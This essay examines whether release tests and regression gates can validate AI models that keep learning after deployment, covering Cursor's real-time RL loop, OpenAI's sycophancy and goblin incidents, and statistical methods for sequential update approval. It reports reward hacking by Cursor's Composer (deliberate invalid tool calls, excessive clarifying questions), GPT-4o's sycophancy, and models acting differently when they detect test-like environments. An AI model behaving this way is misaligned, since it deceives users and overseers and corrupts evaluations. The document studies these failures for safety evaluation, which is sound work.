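# Can release tests validate AI models that keep learning after deployment?

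## Why tests at release assume a model that does not change

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights. The developer sets those weights by training the model, first on a very large body of text and then on examples and ratings of good answers. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, even while the model is in use. The developer tests the finished model, publishes the results (often in a "model card" or "system card" that describes its capabilities and risks) and then deploys it. In continual learning, the system keeps learning from experience after deployment, through stored memory or changes to its weights.

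Release testing developed around models that do not change after release. Testers examine one version of a model and assume that users will get the same version. If the model keeps learning after deployment, that assumption may not hold, however good the tests are.

### An ordinary release

Suppose a developer wants to replace the version now serving users (the incumbent) with an updated version (the candidate). The developer first stops training the candidate and saves a checkpoint, a copy of its weights at that moment. The developer then runs all the tests on that copy.

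The core of release testing is a regression suite, a fixed set of tests that the developer runs on each new version to check that nothing that worked before has got worse. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) also lists single-question benchmarks, multi-turn conversations, tasks in which the model acts as an agent with tools, and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Developers also test versions without the harmlessness training, partly to learn what a user might get the model to do by training it further.

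Next, the developer compares the candidate with the current model on the same test items. Very small differences mean little, because even an unchanged model can give different answers when it is run again. Servers process requests in batches, and a different batch slightly alters the low-precision arithmetic. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, re-ran two unchanged models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with different batches, and 0.71% and 0.95% of the models' multiple-choice decisions changed. In open-ended chat, the substance of 11–21% of responses changed.

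The next step is the release gate, a rule that lets a new version go out only if its results meet set thresholds. For example, a gate might require that the candidate score no more than one point below the current version in any subject and refuse at least 99% of a list of dangerous requests. If the candidate passes, the developer deploys the same checkpoint that the testers examined. Filters and monitors then check it in use, but as Pacchiardi and colleagues point out, developers calibrate those monitors on the pre-release tests, so they also depend on the model not changing.

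Concluding that a product is acceptable because one checkpoint passed its tests requires assuming that the model will not change after release and that every user gets the same model. Pacchiardi and colleagues call these assumptions temporal invariance and user invariance. In their notation, a system's answer to an input $x$ comes from a probability distribution $p(\cdot \mid z, x)$, where $z$ is the system's internal state (its weights, plus any memories and earlier messages it carries). In a frozen system, $z$ keeps its release value, so the distribution depends only on $x$. A test before release then samples from the same distribution as any user's request six months later. The test suite may still contain the wrong questions, but that is a separate problem. Once $z$ depends on the date or the user, a test result describes only one value of $z$, and applying it to other values requires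 an argument that they are close enough.

### Five ways for the assumptions to fail

Pacchiardi and colleagues classify AI systems by where they store what they learn. A *frozen* system carries nothing from one query to the next. An *in-context* learner accumulates information within a session and loses it when the session ends. A *storage-based* learner writes to an external store that survives across sessions, while its weights stay fixed. A *parameter-based* learner updates its weights or other parameters from experience. One product can combine several of these.

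In-context learning weakens the first assumption slightly, because long conversations can make a model's guardrails less effective. But the model's state resets when each session ends, so a developer can test long conversations before release and expect the results to hold afterward. Five other arrangements weaken the assumption more.

| Arrangement | What changes after the test | Same model tomorrow? | Same model for every user? | Level |
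|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequently retrained checkpoints | The developer trains on recent use and ships a new checkpoint every few hours or days | Only until the next checkpoint | Yes | A series of frozen models |
| Continuous weight updates | The weights move while the model serves users | No | Yes, if all users share one copy | Parameter-based |
| Per-user adapters | A small set of added weights follows one user or customer | Only if the adapter stops learning | No | Parameter-based, if the adapter keeps learning |
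| Test-time training | Some weights change while the model processes the input it is answering | Only if the weights reset | Only if the weights reset | Parameter-based if the change persists, otherwise close to in-context |
| Memory with fixed weights | Notes, files and retrieved documents accumulate | No | No | Storage-based |

**Frequently retrained checkpoints** are in production. According to *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025), the coding-assistant company Cursor updates its Tab model several times a day. Cursor itself reports a new checkpoint every five hours for another model, Composer. Each checkpoint stays fixed while in use, so both assumptions still hold, but for hours instead of months. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new version releases from their definition of continual learning because such releases lack continuous, autonomous adaptation. That distinction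 looks like a matter of degree when a model is retrained on users' reactions every five hours.

**Continuous weight updates** are still at the research stage, at least for general-purpose models. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a scheme in which a model gathers experience on the users' side, a server trains it on that experience, and the updated model returns to users to gather more. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) tests the idea on a small scale. The researchers trained a model on previously logged feedback, deployed it on a second batch of tasks with a simulated user, and trained it again on that user's reactions. Every method they compared improved on a fixed test set after both rounds. However, two rounds with a simulated user cannot reveal slow drift, and a higher test score does not show how behaviour changed outside the test set.

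As of early October 2026, no frontier developer appears to have announced the release of a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. Wilf-Townsend wrote in December 2025 that no laboratory had released one. In January 2026, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* described the weights of deployed frontier models as frozen, and in May Pacchiardi and colleagues still classed weight changes after deployment as research. Business software adapts even less. In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *Next AI advantage will be continuous improvement* said that most systems do not automatically learn from corrections.

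**Per-user adapters** exist in a limited form. An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes the behaviour of a shared base model, and the most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Transformer reports that Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers tune its Gemini models this way. The customer orders a training run and receives a fixed result. This breaks the assumption that all users share the same model, but not the assumption that the model stays the same over time. An adapter that kept learning from one person's daily life would break both. Stephanie Chan (2025) treats that case as hypothetical in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, her keynote to CoLLAS, a conference on continual learning. She asks the audience to imagine half the world's adults with a personal assistant that keeps learning about their lives, or every Fortune 500 company with its own model,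 updated every minute.

**Test-time training**, which means updating some of a model's weights while it processes an input, is also still at the research stage. (Wilf-Townsend uses the phrase more loosely, for any learning after release.) In Google's Titans architecture, first published in December 2024, a small memory module updates its own weights in response to surprising input, while the larger core stays frozen. The model therefore has different weights at the end of a long document than at the start. If the module is reset to its release weights before the next user, a test suite can still cover it, because testers can leave the learning switched on and reset the module after each item. If the changes persist, it becomes a case of continuous updating.

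**Memory with fixed weights** is normal in consumer assistants, which store facts about the user and consult them in later sessions. Agents also write files and reusable instructions for themselves. The weights stay the same, but two users who ask the same question can get answers drawn from different distributions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) excludes memory from continual learning because memory is much easier to repair. An operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. That difference is real, but it concerns what happens after a fault appears. The broader definition, which includes memory, is better suited to judging whether a test result still describes the system.

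Memory is also harder to test in advance than weights are. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* discusses an observation by the researcher Alex Mallen that testers may be able to fabricate a memory bank as large as a real one, but will struggle to reproduce the chains of cause and effect that form in it over months of work.

### Whether a test result expires

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's essay uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to argue that evaluations expire. Before deployment, CodeBot refuses to write malware, has limited ability to exploit known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. It then learns from its users for six months. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for good reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them. Other users push back on refusals, many of them legitimately, and because the updates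 favour whatever satisfies users, CodeBot gradually refuses less. It may also learn to behave more cautiously on inputs that look like formal tests than on ordinary ones, which would make later tests unreliable too. After six months, without any attack, the original evaluation no longer describes the system, which is why the essay describes evaluations as having a "half-life".

Chan reaches the same conclusion by looking at how models are tested in practice. Model cards report tests on a static model at release, so the results may not hold once the model changes, and the tests cost too much to run continually. Continual testing might also make the tests unreliable, because the model can adapt to them if test questions or scores reach the learning process. The Oxford essay raises the same concern.

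CodeBot is a thought experiment, and "half-life" is a metaphor, since neither source measures a rate of decay. The evidence comes from deliberate further training, which Chan calls weak continual learning. She cites one result in which fine-tuning on benign and commonly used datasets weakened a model's safety training, and another in which training on a small web corpus turned GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, back into something like a raw text predictor. Pacchiardi and colleagues add a case in which rewards for a "Nerdy" conversational personality made a model more inclined to mention goblins. These cases establish that a modest update can shift behaviour that nobody meant to change. The argument for expiry also requires that small daily updates, under a developer's control, add up to the same thing, which these cases do not establish.

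At any instant, a learning model is a particular set of numbers, and Transformer writes that its knowledge can be "captured by a snapshot of its current weights". A developer can copy those weights (and the memory store, if there is one), switch off learning in the copy and run the whole test suite on it. On this view, continual learning produces more releases, which release testing can handle. Testing a copy also addresses part of Chan's worry about corrupted tests, because the tests need not affect the live model, provided that nobody trains on the test logs.

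People who stress that test results expire mostly accept that a system can be retested as it learns. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose evaluating whole trajectories of learning, in part by suspending the system's learning at regular intervals and testing it. They agree that testing after every step of adaptation would be ideal, and that it works in traditional online learning, where a system learns a sequence of well-defined tasks. But they object that a general-purpose system has too many tasks to test, and that a system which learns separately for each user has too many instances. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* also lists checkpoint tests at intervals as an option, but says they would take a large amount of resources.

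So the disagreement depends on the quantities Chan names: how many models there are, how often they update and how large the updates are. One shared model with a new checkpoint every five hours yields about 1,750 versions a year. A million users with adapters that retrain daily would yield 365 million. Testing each version as a frozen model is plausible in the first case but hopeless in the second, unless we can infer from tests of some versions how the others behave. Whether we can depends on the size of the updates.

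### Looking at the data more than once

Frequent testing creates a statistical problem that a single release test avoids. For example, a test might allow an update to change at most 2% of the decisions it was not meant to affect. The tester runs the updated and current models on the same sampled requests, counts the changed decisions and computes an upper bound on the true rate of change, using a method whose bound falls below the true rate at most 5% of the time. The update passes if the bound is below 2%. With an ordinary bound, 149 samples with no changes are enough to pass, because an update with a true rate of 2% would produce no changes in 149 samples with probability $0.98^{149}$, just under 5%.

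The 5% chance of a false pass, the acceptance of an update that breaks the requirement, applies only when testers check the result once, at a sample size fixed beforehand. Testers of a live system rarely do this. They watch the count as it comes in and stop when the result looks good enough, and each recheck gives a bad update another chance to pass by luck.

Usama and Qadir measured the effect by simulation. They generated 2,000 streams of up to 20,000 samples from an update whose true rate was exactly at the 2% limit, which they count as a failure, and stopped each stream at the first pass. Recomputing an ordinary bound every 5 samples falsely certified the update in 33% of streams, compared with 4.4% when the bound was computed once at the end. The limit itself is the worst case, and at a true rate of 2.5% the repeated checks passed only 5.9%. But a developer who tunes updates to get just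 under a threshold will produce many candidates close to it.

The remedy is an anytime-valid bound, a statistical bound that stays correct however often testers check the data and whenever they stop. It works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with one coin and repeatedly bets against the claim that the true rate is 2%, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If it is true, the gambler's expected wealth never grows, and the chance of ever reaching 20 coins is at most one in 20. The tester runs this game against every possible rate, rules out a rate only if the gambler betting against it has reached 20 coins, and uses the highest remaining rate as the upper bound. Because the one-in-20 limit covers the whole game, the tester can check the data at any time without weakening the guarantee.

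In the simulation, this bound falsely certified 0.05% of the updates at the limit, or one stream in 2,000, but it needs more samples than the ordinary bound. With the version that Usama and Qadir use, the gambler's wealth after $t$ samples without a change is $1/((t+1) \times 0.98^t)$, which passes 20 at the 451st sample, whereas the ordinary bound needed 149. For an update with a true rate of 1%, well inside the limit, the median wait was 2,340 samples, compared with 390 for the unsafe method of rechecking. Many of the extra samples are needed because the bound covers every possible limit at once. A variant that tests only one limit, declared in advance, passed the same 1% update after a median of 1,070 samples and kept false passes at 3.3%.

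The guarantee assumes independent samples of the same traffic and a true rate that stays constant throughout, so neither the incumbent nor the candidate can change while the tester counts. A candidate that keeps learning during the count has no single rate for the bound to cover.

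## Running the whole suite on every update

The simplest way to keep release testing for a model that learns from use is to train it in steps. The developer collects a few hours of experience, trains a candidate on it, runs the full regression suite and deploys the candidate only if it passes the release gate. Users always get a frozen model that has passed its tests.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

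Cursor works this way with Composer, the model behind its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that gives a model's behaviour a score, called the reward, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Most of Composer's RL takes place in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues point out that simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person using it, so real-time RL takes its rewards from real users.

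Each cycle starts with the checkpoint that users currently have. Cursor's software records how people respond to Composer's work, and Cursor turns billions of tokens (word fragments) from these interactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights to produce a candidate. Because the candidate may be worse in unexpected ways, Cursor runs it through its test suites and deploys it if they show no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours. This speed also helps training, because the rewards should come from interactions with the same weights that Cursor is about to adjust. Training on older data is harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

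The main suite is CursorBench. Jain (2026) explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that its tasks come from real sessions of Cursor's engineers, and that the company finds them by tracing finished code back to the request that produced it. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median task involves changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two public benchmarks, yet the median request is only 390 characters. Cursor runs the tasks several times and averages the results to reduce noise. Smaller suites test other behaviour, such as how well the model follows instructions and whether it leaves the code alone when the user has only asked a question.

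Cursor tests its training checkpoints on a fixed copy of its production software, so that the model behaves as it would for users. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, says that during training the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one, and behaves differently in the fake one. A model could do the same in a release test that looked artificial.

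Jackson and colleagues report that the method improved Composer 1.5 in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users and compare the results. Edits that stayed in the user's codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. These are Cursor's own figures, reported without sample sizes or margins of error. At least part of the reward comes from edits, so the first figure may be close to what Cursor trained the model to increase. The results are decent evidence that the loop can improve its targets, but they show little about whether anything else got worse.

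It is unclear whether the loop is still running. A couple of weeks after Composer 2 launched, Cassano said that Cursor was shipping a new version every few hours and trying to shorten the interval. In May, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* described the new model's training without mentioning real-time RL. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August. Cursor (2026) presented Grok 4.6, a joint model, as an early result of the merger, but did not say whether the five-hour updates continue.

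### How Composer gamed its rewards

Training on rewards can lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the developer wanted. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases.

The first involved tool calls, the commands that Composer issues to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. An invalid call therefore spared Composer the penalty for failing a task, and Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues do not say how they discovered the problem or how many versions had it.

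In the other case, a bad edit lowered Composer's reward but a clarifying question did not, so Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. A question is often the right response because the request is ambiguous, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking and start editing. Without a correction, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. Cursor "caught this through monitoring" and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues publish a chart of Composer's editing rate over time but do not say what the monitor measured or what triggered it.

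They credit neither discovery to the test suites. The suites probably passed some versions that asked too many questions, because each cycle learns from a version that users already have, and a habit can only grow over several cycles if the deployed versions show it. One of Cursor's smaller suites might even have favoured the change. It tests whether the model refrains from editing when it should, and a model that rarely edits anything would do well on it. (Cursor does not say whether the five-hour gate includes that suite.)

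Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, while users who need working code complain, so each attempted hack becomes a bug report. Jain similarly says that tests on live traffic catch regressions that CursorBench misses, for example when the code satisfies an automated grader but the agent is worse to work with. It is plausible that users expose broken tool calls, which annoy whoever is waiting for the result, but less plausible that they expose faults they enjoy.

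### Two OpenAI updates that passed

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o in ChatGPT sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it resembles what Cursor does every five hours, although OpenAI did not train GPT-4o in a continuous loop and this was one of about five major updates in a year.

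According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline evaluations (tests on fixed sets of prompts) generally looked good, including those for behaviour. None of the tests that decided the launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. In the A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before launch, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results than to these impressions and launched the update.

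The A/B tests were a weak check on this update. They tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the update had trained the model partly on those same ratings. If people like flattery in the short term, the reward and the A/B test will both favour it. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI post about the same update, blames too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI also thinks that several changes, each beneficial when tested alone, may have combined to cause the problem.

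The testers were the only check that caught the problem. Willison (2025) says OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode was following the automated tests and A/B results instead of the testers. OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative, and that it is adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process. Those tests improve the suite, but OpenAI could write them only after it knew what to look for.

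The delay would also have been much worse in a fast loop. OpenAI needed two days of real use to see that something was wrong, and about another day to roll the model back. In two days, a five-hour loop would have shipped nine more versions, each trained on users' reactions to a flattering model.

The second update had a fault too small for anyone to test for. As section 1 mentioned, rewards for a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT made OpenAI's models more inclined to mention goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked OpenAI to include the word in the check, which showed that its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175%.

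OpenAI did not find the cause until after GPT-5.4, when mentions rose again. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output. When OpenAI compared training outputs for the same tasks, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to those with goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. Although OpenAI had applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in outputs with and without the prompt.

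OpenAI writes that no "tanking eval" pointed to the problem. A single mention of a goblin does no harm and does not make an answer wrong, so a regression suite would have caught the trend only if someone had thought to count them. By the time OpenAI found the cause, it had already started training GPT-5.5, and the example answers for that training contained many of the same creatures. OpenAI had retired the Nerdy personality by then, yet GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. About four months passed between the first clear signs and the retirement of the personality. A model updated every five hours would have gone through almost 600 updates in that time.

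These cases show that a pass covers only what the suite measures. People noticed the other problems by talking to the model or looking at how others used it, and those checks are the hardest to repeat every five hours. The cases do not show that gating fails in general, because people rarely write publicly about the bad updates that a gate stopped.

### What 1,752 gates a year would cost

An update every five hours allows up to 1,752 gates a year. In September 2025, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a checkpoint of Tab, its autocomplete model, and collect the data for the next step. That pace would allow 4,380 to 5,840 gates a year.

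Cursor does not publish the cost of a gate or the number of tasks in it, but published costs per task allow a rough estimate. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, compares coding agents and gives a mean cost of $0.44 per task for Composer 2.5 in fast mode. If a gate has 500 tasks and the developer runs each three times, one gate costs $660, and 1,752 gates a year cost about $1.16 million. With Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting, at $4.14 per task, the same tests would cost about $10.9 million. A developer testing its own model would probably pay less, and Cursor charges a sixth as much per token for the slower version of Composer 2.5.

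A company of Cursor's size can afford that. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) cites reports that the company's annualised revenue exceeded $2 billion, and $1.16 million is about 0.06% of $2 billion.

Staffing the tests is a bigger problem. Suppose five testers each spend a working day testing every candidate model, and a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year.

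| Interval between updates | Gates a year | Cost of running the suite | Full-time testers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About ten weeks | 5 | $3,300 | Fewer than 1 |
| One day | 365 | $241,000 | 8 |
| Five hours | 1,752 | $1.16 million | 39 |
| Two hours | 4,380 | $2.89 million | 97 |
| Ten minutes | 52,560 | $34.7 million | 1,168 |

A rich company could hire 39 testers, but each would need eight hours to examine a candidate due for release in five hours. The developer can shorten the review, have people check only some candidates, or call them in when the automated results look suspicious.

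The last option can also take a lot of time. Suppose a gate consists of CursorBench and the five smaller suites in Cursor's technical report, and each suite wrongly flags a harmless update 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, 26% of harmless updates, or about 460 a year, will trigger at least one flag. The developer then has to investigate more than one false alarm a day or loosen the thresholds and let more bad updates through.

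The suite must also grow to detect small changes. Composer 2 solved 61.3% of CursorBench tasks. If two versions are equally good at that level and each gets 1,500 independent runs, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. A gate that blocks a candidate only when the drop is statistically significant at the 5% level would miss a real two-point drop about 70% of the time. To catch a one-point drop 80% of the time, the developer would need about 29,000 runs per version. At $0.44 each, that is $12,900 per gate and $22.6 million a year. Noise is somewhat lower in real suites, because a model solves some tasks every time and others never.

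Shortening the interval between updates makes the damage from any one update harder to detect, because a smaller batch of experience should usually change the model less. Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many runs. If halving the interval halves the typical drop, the developer needs eight times as many runs per year, because there are also twice as many gates. The developer can get around this by comparing each candidate with a version from a month ago as well as with the incumbent, since a decline that builds up over many updates is easier to detect than any single step. More gates also make a false pass somewhere in the series more likely, even if each gate is reliable.

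The suite also changes. According to Jain, Cursor refreshes CursorBench every few months to keep up with how developers use agents. If a suite lasts three months, a five-hour loop can test up to 438 candidates on it. When Cursor moved to CursorBench 3.1 in May 2026, it warned that scores from different versions should not be compared. Each time the suite changes, a developer therefore has to rerun at least the current model, and preferably some older ones, on the new suite.

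Cost alone rules out running the whole suite on every update to individual models. At $660 per gate, testing the million adapters imagined in section 1, each retrained daily, would cost about $241 billion a year.

### When updates arrive faster than the tests can run

Adding machines can shorten a gate only until every task runs at once. The gate then takes as long as the slowest task, plus setup and grading time. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at maximum reasoning, the slowest agent named in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, took 17.7 minutes per task, so a gate for such an agent could not finish in ten minutes, however many machines the developer used.

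Training can already produce new weights faster than that. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provided infrastructure for Composer 2's training, says in the Sequoia Capital interview that each training step took 5 to 15 minutes. Those steps were in simulated training, and Cursor did not send the weights from each one to users. If it had, the next weights would often have been ready before the tests on the current ones finished.

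A developer could overlap the gates so that every version still gets a full test. With a new candidate every ten minutes and a gate that takes half an hour, three gates would run at the same time. But users would always have a version about three updates old, and they would be reacting to those older weights. Cursor tries to avoid training on such stale data. To avoid it completely, a developer has to pause the model's learning until the candidate has passed and users have tried it, so the shortest possible interval between updates includes the length of the gate.

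Longer tasks will make the gates slower. Jain expects most development work to shift to long-running agents within a year, and says that testing them will require cheaper grading and a way to make results reproducible when a task depends on outside services. But longer tasks also slow learning. Composer now gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, whereas an agent that works alone for several hours gets it much later. Cassano therefore expects that Cursor will eventually have to lengthen its update interval. Gates for coding agents may thus be able to keep up with the updates.

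When a model's weights change while it is serving users, people use the changed model before its test results arrive. The developer can hold changes back until they pass the tests, but this turns continuous learning back into a series of releases. Alternatively, the developer can let changes take effect and test a copy of the model afterwards.

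## Can a fixed suite certify an unlimited series of updates?

Each test result describes one version, whether the tests run before a change takes effect or on a copy afterwards. A developer who plans to update a model indefinitely also needs to know about the whole series, such as the chance that a bad version will ever reach users. Even if a gate works as designed on every update, it can eventually let a bad version through.

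### Rare mistakes add up

If each bad update has a chance $\eta$ of passing the gate, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $G$ bad updates passes is

$$1 - (1 - \eta)^G.$$

With $\eta$ = 1% and $G$ = 100, the chance of passing at least one bad update is 63%. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) point out in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* that this chance approaches 100% as the series grows, even if the developer collects new test data for every update. Only bad updates count towards $G$, so the chance rises more slowly when most candidates are harmless. If one candidate in 20 is bad, a loop that produces a candidate every five hours produces about 88 bad ones a year. A gate that passes 5% of bad candidates has a 99% chance of passing at least one of those 88.

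The harm from one false pass depends on the fault. If the next update repairs it, users have a slightly worse model for five hours. But when a model learns from its own use, a fault can carry over to its successors, as the goblins did in OpenAI's models.

The usual remedy is an error budget, a total chance of a false pass that the developer divides among all the updates. Equal shares work only if the developer knows how many updates there will be. For an unlimited series the shares have to shrink, and one rule gives update number $r$ the share

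$$\delta_r = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 r^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the total budget. The first update gets 61% of the budget, the second 15% and the tenth 0.6%. Because $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, the shares never add up to more than $\delta$. The chance of any false pass is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it stays below $\delta$ too, whether or not the updates are independent.

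The tiny later shares are cheaper than they look. In section 1, 149 samples without a change were enough to show, with a 5% chance of error, that an update altered fewer than 2% of decisions. If the developer spreads the same 5% over an unlimited series, the first update needs 173 unchanged samples, and the 1,752nd, at the end of a year of five-hour updates, needs 913. Each unchanged sample multiplies the chance of a false pass by 0.98, so the evidence builds up quickly. (A practical test would use more samples and tolerate a few changes. A good update that alters 0.1% of decisions would get through 913 samples without a change only 40% of the time.)

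### Losses too small for any one gate

Suppose a suite has 1,000 items, the incumbent gets 80% of them right, and the gate raises an alarm if the candidate scores at least 3.6 points lower. That threshold is two standard errors of the difference between two such scores, treated as independent samples. Now suppose that every update lowers accuracy by 0.1 point, or one item in 1,000. Each loss is far below the threshold, so sampling error triggers the alarm for only about 2.5% of updates, compared with 2.2% if accuracy had not changed. After 36 updates the model has lost 3.6 points, which takes seven and a half days if it updates every five hours.

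Comparing the two versions item by item removes some of the noise, but not enough to detect one lost item. When Usama and Qadir re-ran an unchanged model, seven to ten decisions per 1,000 changed.

Statisticians know this kind of decline from drug trials. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one. If each new drug is compared only with the last one approved, a series of slightly worse drugs can all pass, a problem called bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same problem in diagnostic software that keeps learning. The paper defines an update as acceptable if the update improves at least one measure and worsens no other by more than a set margin.

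In one of their simulations, the margin was 5 points and the two measures were sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). Each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each update. Every update meets the definition of acceptable, so even a test with no sampling error would approve it. But two updates lower both measures by 1.25 points, and 20 updates lower them by 12.5. A policy that compared each proposed model only with the model it would replace consistently let both measures decline. More test data cannot prevent this, because each approval is already correct under the definition.

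The extra comparison suggested in section 2, with an older version, helps here if that version stays fixed. In the example with 1,000 items, a comparison with the original version has a 50% chance of raising the alarm at the 36th update and a 97% chance at the 72nd, which comes after 15 days.

Comparing updates only with a fixed reference is a poor safeguard, however. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, the proposed models improved for 15 rounds and then alternately declined and improved. A policy that compared them only with the original did about as badly as approving everything, because a model that has improved greatly can lose most of the gain and still beat the original. The policies that worked best against creep required each candidate to be acceptable relative to every version approved so far. The extra comparisons need no statistical correction, because a candidate must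 pass all of them and adding one can only make a false pass less likely. A developer with hundreds of old versions might compare each candidate only with the current version, the original and the best version so far.

Feng and colleagues also limit how often mistakes happen. In their simulations, the first of these policies allowed an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds, and the error budget used on an update became available again once the update left the window. In a five-hour loop, that would still permit more than 20 bad approvals a year. They also considered an infinite window, which would give a lifetime guarantee, but the budget would never be restored and the tests would become too strict to approve many updates, a problem statisticians call "alpha-death". A developer can avoid this by testing each new update on a larger sample, if it can get one, but in a hospital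 the number of patients limits the sample size.

These policies also assume that the population stays the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that earlier methods control the error rate only if the data always come from the same distribution. If users' requests change so much that the ranking of the versions keeps changing, it is hard even to say which approvals were bad.

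### When the suite shapes the next candidate

The shrinking error budget assumes new samples for every update, but a regression suite reuses the same cases. Developers keep the changes that raise the score, so each result affects the next candidate, and some of those changes help only on the cases in the suite. Sun and colleagues prove that this problem can be extreme. If whoever proposes the updates can read the stored cases, a version can pass the suite by copying the correct decision on every one of them, yet make the wrong decision on every other case.

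One defence is to reveal only whether each update passed, a setting that Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) consider in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*. The developer's possible choices then form a tree. The first candidate does not depend on any result, the second can depend on whether the first passed, and so on, so a series of $T$ updates has $2^T - 1$ possible candidates. An error budget that covers all of them also covers whichever path the developer takes. Ten updates require a budget for 1,023 candidates, and 20 require one for more than a million.

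That is still feasible. Section 2 estimated that a five-hour loop could test 438 candidates on a suite that lasts three months. Testing whether a single update alters fewer than 2% of decisions requires 149 unchanged samples. Dividing the 5% error budget equally among all $2^{438} - 1$ possible candidates raises that requirement to about 15,200, and each further update in the plan adds about 34. Drawing new samples for each of the 438 updates, with the shrinking budget, would take almost 300,000.

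A fixed test set can certify a limited series of updates if the developer makes it large enough at the start, then stops updating the model or replaces the test set after the planned number of updates. This method doesn't work for an unlimited series because the required size keeps growing with the number of updates. The test items must also be a random sample of real use, and the developer may learn only whether each update passed or failed. Developers normally read the scores and examine the failures, which reveals far more.

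Equal division also assigns most of the budget to candidates that nobody will build. The 2022 method lets the developer assign more of it to the likely paths, and when an update passes, its share goes to later tests. The method also uses the similarity between successive versions. In the experiments, it approved many more good updates than equal division did, with the same protection.

### New test data for every version

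Sun and colleagues combine the shrinking error budget with new data in a method called continual validation. They apply it to AI analysts, systems that examine data and make a yes-or-no decision. One of their analysts decides whether a copy of a drug delivers its active ingredient to the body in the same way as the original. The method aims to keep the chance of a false claim, such as declaring two drugs equivalent when they are not, to at most 5% in any situation covered by the tests.

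Anyone can propose an update, including the analyst. The validator first freezes the entire new version, including its model, prompts, tools, code and memory. It then simulates new datasets in which the claim is false by construction, for example data from two drugs whose true difference lies exactly at the legal limit. It does this for scenarios that differ in number of patients, dropout rate and other conditions. It calculates an upper bound on the version's error rate in each scenario from the number of false claims the version makes, using the share $\delta_r$ of the error budget. The version goes into use only if the bound is at or below a validation level in every scenario.

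With a lifetime budget of $\delta$ = 0.005, the validation level is 0.0452, slightly stricter than the 5% target. The difference pays for the small chance that a bad version is in use. Sun and colleagues prove that the chance of ever deploying a version above the validation level, in a scenario it was tested on, is at most 0.005, however many updates there are and however anyone chooses them. Copying stored answers is useless, since the validator creates the data after freezing the version. Creep cannot push the error rate past the limit either, because the limit is an absolute one. (Usefulness can still decline, unless the developer adds a test for it.)

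The method also has to let good updates through. For an update whose error rate is at least $\gamma$ below the validation level $\alpha'$, a sufficient number of datasets per scenario is

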